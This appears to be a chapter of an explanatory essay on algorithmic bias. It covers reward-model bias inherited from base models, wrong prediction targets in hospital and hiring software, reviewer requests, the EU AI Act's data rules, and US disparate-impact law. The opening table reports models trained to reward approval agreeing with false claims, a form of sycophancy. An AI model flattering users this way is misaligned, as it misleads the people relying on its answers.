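| Base model | Reward for approval | Reward for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
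| First | 60% | 30% |
| Second | 70% | 40% |

Changing the reward makes a difference of 30 percentage points, compared with 10 for changing the base model, so the developer should work on the reward first. With the better reward, the first model still agrees with 30 percent of false claims, so the developer would also need to look at the fine-tuning examples and the base model. For dialect prejudice, changing the base model might make the larger difference.

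Yang and colleagues compared the same model before and after preference training, which comes close to changing only the reward. Christian and colleagues instead kept the preference data the same and changed the base model. They used reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma to score every word or word fragment in each model's vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Even when the same developer had used the same preference data, a reward model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and one built on Llama gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom".

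Other differences in training might have explained this, so the researchers trained reward models on Llama and Gemma with the same settings and the same set of about 77,000 comparisons. The Llama version again favoured words about individual achievement, and the Gemma version favoured words about relationships. The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. The original pretrained models had the same difference, which is strong evidence that the reward models inherited it.

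With another dataset, it took about 100,000 preference comparisons to largely remove the gap between Llama and Gemma. But when Christian and colleagues used Qwen, a Chinese model, as the base, a gap remained even after that many. These experiments measured general values and did not test how the models treat different groups of people.

A developer who gives two base models the same preference data may still end up with two different rewards, because each reward model also starts from a base model. To change only the language model, the developer has to use one finished reward model for both. Even then, the comparison alone can't show what caused a difference between base models such as Llama and Gemma, which differ in design as well as training text.

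*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found a bias in reward models that the test could help explain. The models matched human preferences about 4 percent less accurately on average for texts in African American Language, another name for AAE, than for texts in mainstream white English. They also often gave the AAE texts lower scores. The raters may have included too few people who speak the dialect, or the reward models may have inherited a prejudice from pretraining. A developer could train reward models from several base models on the same ratings. If they all score the dialect lower by the same amount, the ratings are the first thing to check, and raters who speak AAE should rate a random sample of the texts. If the penalty varies widely with the base model, new ratings alone may not remove it.

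## What a reviewer should ask for and what the law requires

The developer of a reward model can look for the source of a bias by training new versions. An outside reviewer, such as a regulator, a journalist or a hospital buying software, can do this only if the developer cooperates. The table lists what to ask for.

| Request | What it helps the reviewer find out |
|---|---|
| The label's definition, and how its values got into the records | Whether someone could correct the entries without changing what the column means |
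| The loss, and the rule that turns scores into decisions | Whether the objective leaves out something the organisation values |
| The targets the developers rejected, and why | Whether another reasonable target would have produced a smaller disparity |
| Scores linked to people's groups and to an outcome other than the label | Whether equal scores mean the same thing in each group |
| Permission to retrain the model | How much the disparity changes with the label, the objective or the data |

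A company that kept a written record like the furniture chain's will have the first three ready. A customer can sometimes supply the fourth. Researchers found the racial bias in the hospital software using one hospital's records, and the manufacturer joined in later. If a company won't hand over its model, it can still retrain the model to the reviewer's instructions and report the results.

### What scores alone can show

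Suppose a bank gives a reviewer only the group and score of each applicant. The bank approves everyone who scores above 0.9, which is 60 percent of group A and 45 percent of group B. The reviewer can confirm the gap and try other thresholds. If a threshold of 0.75 would approve 72 percent of A and 70 percent of B, most of the gap depends on the decision rule. But if the gap is about 15 points at every reasonable threshold, the reviewer can't tell why, because missing repayment records, a label that measures profit, and a real difference in repayment could all produce the same scores.

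Adding the labels would show how well the model predicts them for each group, but not whether the target is right or the labels are accurate. In Amsterdam, journalists could calculate how often the welfare model wrongly flagged each group, but they could not tell whether investigators had judged the groups by the same standard.

A reviewer who can get only two things should therefore ask for the label's definition and an independent outcome. The reviewer can use the outcome to check whether people with equal scores have unequal needs, and the definition to help decide whether to correct the records or replace the target. Estimating how much either repair would help requires retraining the model.

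### A procedure for finding wrong targets

Two of the researchers behind the hospital study later helped write *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for organisations that want to check their own software. It recommends four steps: list every algorithm in use, screen each one for bias, retrain or abandon the biased ones, and put someone permanently in charge of preventing new problems.

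Screening begins with two questions: what should the algorithm predict, and what does it predict? The answer to the second can be surprisingly hard to get. In the playbook's main example, the head of a health team says that its "risk engine" predicts risk. Only the developer's promotional material reveals that it predicts the next year's costs. The playbook gives several other mismatches:

| Use | What the tool should identify | What it predicts or measures | Why the difference matters |
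|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling clinic visits | Patients who choose not to come | Any missed appointment | Some groups face more obstacles to getting there |
| Emergency triage | Patients who need immediate attention | A nurse's judgement and the resources a patient will use | Equally urgent patients use different amounts, depending on race and insurance |
| Preventing disease | New cases of a disease | A diagnosis code on an insurance claim | Coding depends on the doctor, the hospital and the insurance |

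The reviewer then takes people with equal scores and compares them across groups on a measure closer to the ideal target. For emergency triage, doctors and nurses at one hospital listed the conditions they would least want to miss, and the team looked for them in the medical records. The existing triage system was much better at catching these conditions in White patients than in Black patients.

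Obermeyer and colleagues report that wrong targets were far more common in their work than models that had the right target but failed some groups. Their experience with dozens of organisations is useful, but they give no counts, and most of their examples come from health care. Their definition of bias is also incomplete, because it only requires people with equal scores to have equal needs. A city's perfect ranking of buildings by defects would pass even if the city had not considered how many people live in each one.

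### Datasheets and model cards

Many developers already document their work using datasheets or model cards. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018, modelling them on the documents that come with electronic components. A datasheet describes a dataset, including why its makers created it, whom it covers, whether each case has a label and how they obtained the data. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. A model card describes a trained model's intended uses, its data and its performance for different groups.

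Either document could help an alert reader spot a wrong target. A model card for the hospital software might list its use as finding patients who need extra care but give its performance as the error in predicted costs. But neither template specifically requires developers to list the targets they rejected or to test the model against an outcome other than the label. Datasheets are also limited because the people who create a dataset often don't know what others will use it to predict.

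The playbook's own template is better for this purpose because it records the ideal target, the actual target, and the model's performance on both for underserved groups. A line for rejected targets would improve it further.

### What Article 10 of the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Its main provision on data, Article 10, requires datasets to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's intended purpose (European Commission, *Article 10*, text as of 27 July 2026). It also requires companies to look for data gaps and for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination.

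Most of this is about historical-data bias, but two duties come closer to addressing the choice of target. A company's data practices must cover "the relevant design choices", and the company must formulate its assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure.

Suppose a company sells software like the hospital's in the EU, and it counts as high-risk. If the stated purpose is to find the patients with the greatest health needs, the company has to acknowledge its assumption that costs measure need. A regulator could ask for evidence, or argue that cost data are not relevant enough. If the stated purpose is to forecast spending, the same data are clearly relevant. The company isn't entirely free to pick the convenient description, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by how the company describes it in sales material. But Article 10 does not expressly require the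 company to try another target.

The Act's documentation rules require more. Under the European Commission's *Annex IV*, a company must explain what its system "is designed to optimise for", its main design choices and the reasons for them. It must also describe its labelling procedures and how it measured potentially discriminatory impacts. This information would give a reviewer most of the first two items on the list, but the annex does not specifically mention rejected targets or tests against an independent outcome.

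None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, moves the start to 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

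The amendments kept the main requirements of Article 10 but changed who may use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to check for bias. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias when no other data would work. A new Article 4a extends this permission to the organisations that use those systems and to other AI systems, but doesn't require anyone to use it. It also forbids passing the sensitive data to other parties, so an outside reviewer may have to send the company a test to run instead of receiving the data.

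Public bodies that enforce non-discrimination law can request a system's documentation through the authority that supervises the market. This could be valuable, but they will have little to request until companies are required to write that documentation.

### Standards on bias

Technical standards are supposed to turn the Act's general wording into specific steps. In October 2025, the European standards organisations adopted measures to have the key standards ready by the end of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The standard on bias, prEN 18283, was still a draft in November 2026.

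The draft covers bias in data and bias from "algorithm design choices", according to the German standards institute DIN's project page, *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026). That is broader than Article 10's focus on datasets. But the page describes unwanted bias as bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification". On a narrow reading, a company that specified the wrong target could argue that its system was working as specified. A companion draft, prEN 18284, covers dataset quality, including relevance and completeness.

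The existing international document, ISO/IEC TR 24027, is a technical report on measuring and treating bias. CEN-CENELEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2023) shows that it covers every phase of a system's life, from data collection to design and use. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's Special Publication 1270 (2022) divides bias into systemic, human, and statistical or computational kinds, and warns against concentrating on the last. That warning is a good reason to look beyond the dataset, but the publication is guidance that companies don't have to follow.

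### Less discriminatory alternatives in US law

American law on disparate impact starts with the result. It can prohibit a practice that puts a protected group at a disadvantage even if nobody intended to discriminate. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, a report for Courthouse News Service, summarises the traditional test for employment:

1. The plaintiff shows that a specific policy causes a significant statistical disparity.
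2. The employer shows that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

The alternative can be a better measure of what the employer wants. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the Supreme Court ruled against a prison system whose minimum height and weight for guards excluded many women. The prison system argued that the job required strength, but it could have tested strength directly.

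The same reasoning can apply to a model's target. In the hospital study, predicting avoidable costs instead of total costs put more Black patients in the highest-risk group. If the programme's purpose is to prevent avoidable costs, the new target also works better, so it would be a strong candidate for a less discriminatory alternative. If the purpose is to find the patients with the highest total costs, the new target works worse. As with Article 10, the outcome depends largely on who defines the purpose.

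Research on these alternatives has mostly looked for a different model, not a different target. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that several models can usually predict an outcome about equally well but affect protected groups differently, so companies should have a duty to search for the less harmful ones. That duty is a sensible minimum, but a search that keeps the target fixed may miss the best alternative. On the synthetic hospital data, changing the target affected more cases than switching between similarly accurate models.

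Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025), warn that an alternative that looks better on existing data may not do better on new cases. They conclude that the law needs a standard of reasonableness as well as a formula. Amsterdam's model illustrates the risk of relying on existing data, because its bias reversed in the live pilot.

### The federal retreat

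The US government has been abandoning disparate impact. An executive order of 23 April 2025 directed agencies to remove it from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* explains. The effects differ by area.

In employment, the Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines were unconstitutional. Knappenberger reports that, under the department's reading, an employer would only have to show that a practice was rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose, and any alternative would have to be equally effective. The furniture chain could easily defend predicting how long people stay, and a plaintiff who proposed total sales would have to persuade the court that the chain's purpose was broader than keeping staff. But the opinion does not bind courts, and Congress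 wrote disparate impact into the employment statute in 1991, so workers can still sue. The commission has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

On 21 July 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its main regulation against lending discrimination (Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). Courts might not accept the bureau's interpretation of the law. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* reports that states such as California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep strict rules. The Massachusetts settlement with Earnest over its student loans is an example of what states can still do.

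The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed in January 2026 to delete its disparate-impact regulations. Disparate-impact claims rest on court precedent, so landlords and lenders would still have to consider the effects of their policies, as Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) advises.

The retreat matters most for schools, transport agencies and others that receive federal money. The Justice Department rescinded its disparate-impact rules for them in December 2025. The Transportation Department followed in June 2026 (Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department in July (ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals could not sue under such rules, so these claims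 depended on the agencies to enforce them.

### Should the law regulate data or targets?

The best argument for rules about data is that officials can check whether a company has followed them. An inspector can count how many buildings from district B are in a file, then remeasure 100 of them. Deciding whether a city has chosen the right target is harder, because it means deciding what the city's goals should be. A regulator may have neither the knowledge nor the authority to do that.

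But a rule that officials can check easily may still miss the fault. The hospital's claims records would probably have passed an audit of their coverage and accuracy, and the hospital might have taken that as evidence that its software was fair.

The law could address the choice of prediction target without dictating an organisation's goals. It could require a company to name the construct it wants to predict and the label it uses, and to publish how each group averages on an independent measure among people with the same score. An inspector can check all of this. A company might pick a measure that makes its model look fair, so the regulator should choose the measure or require several.
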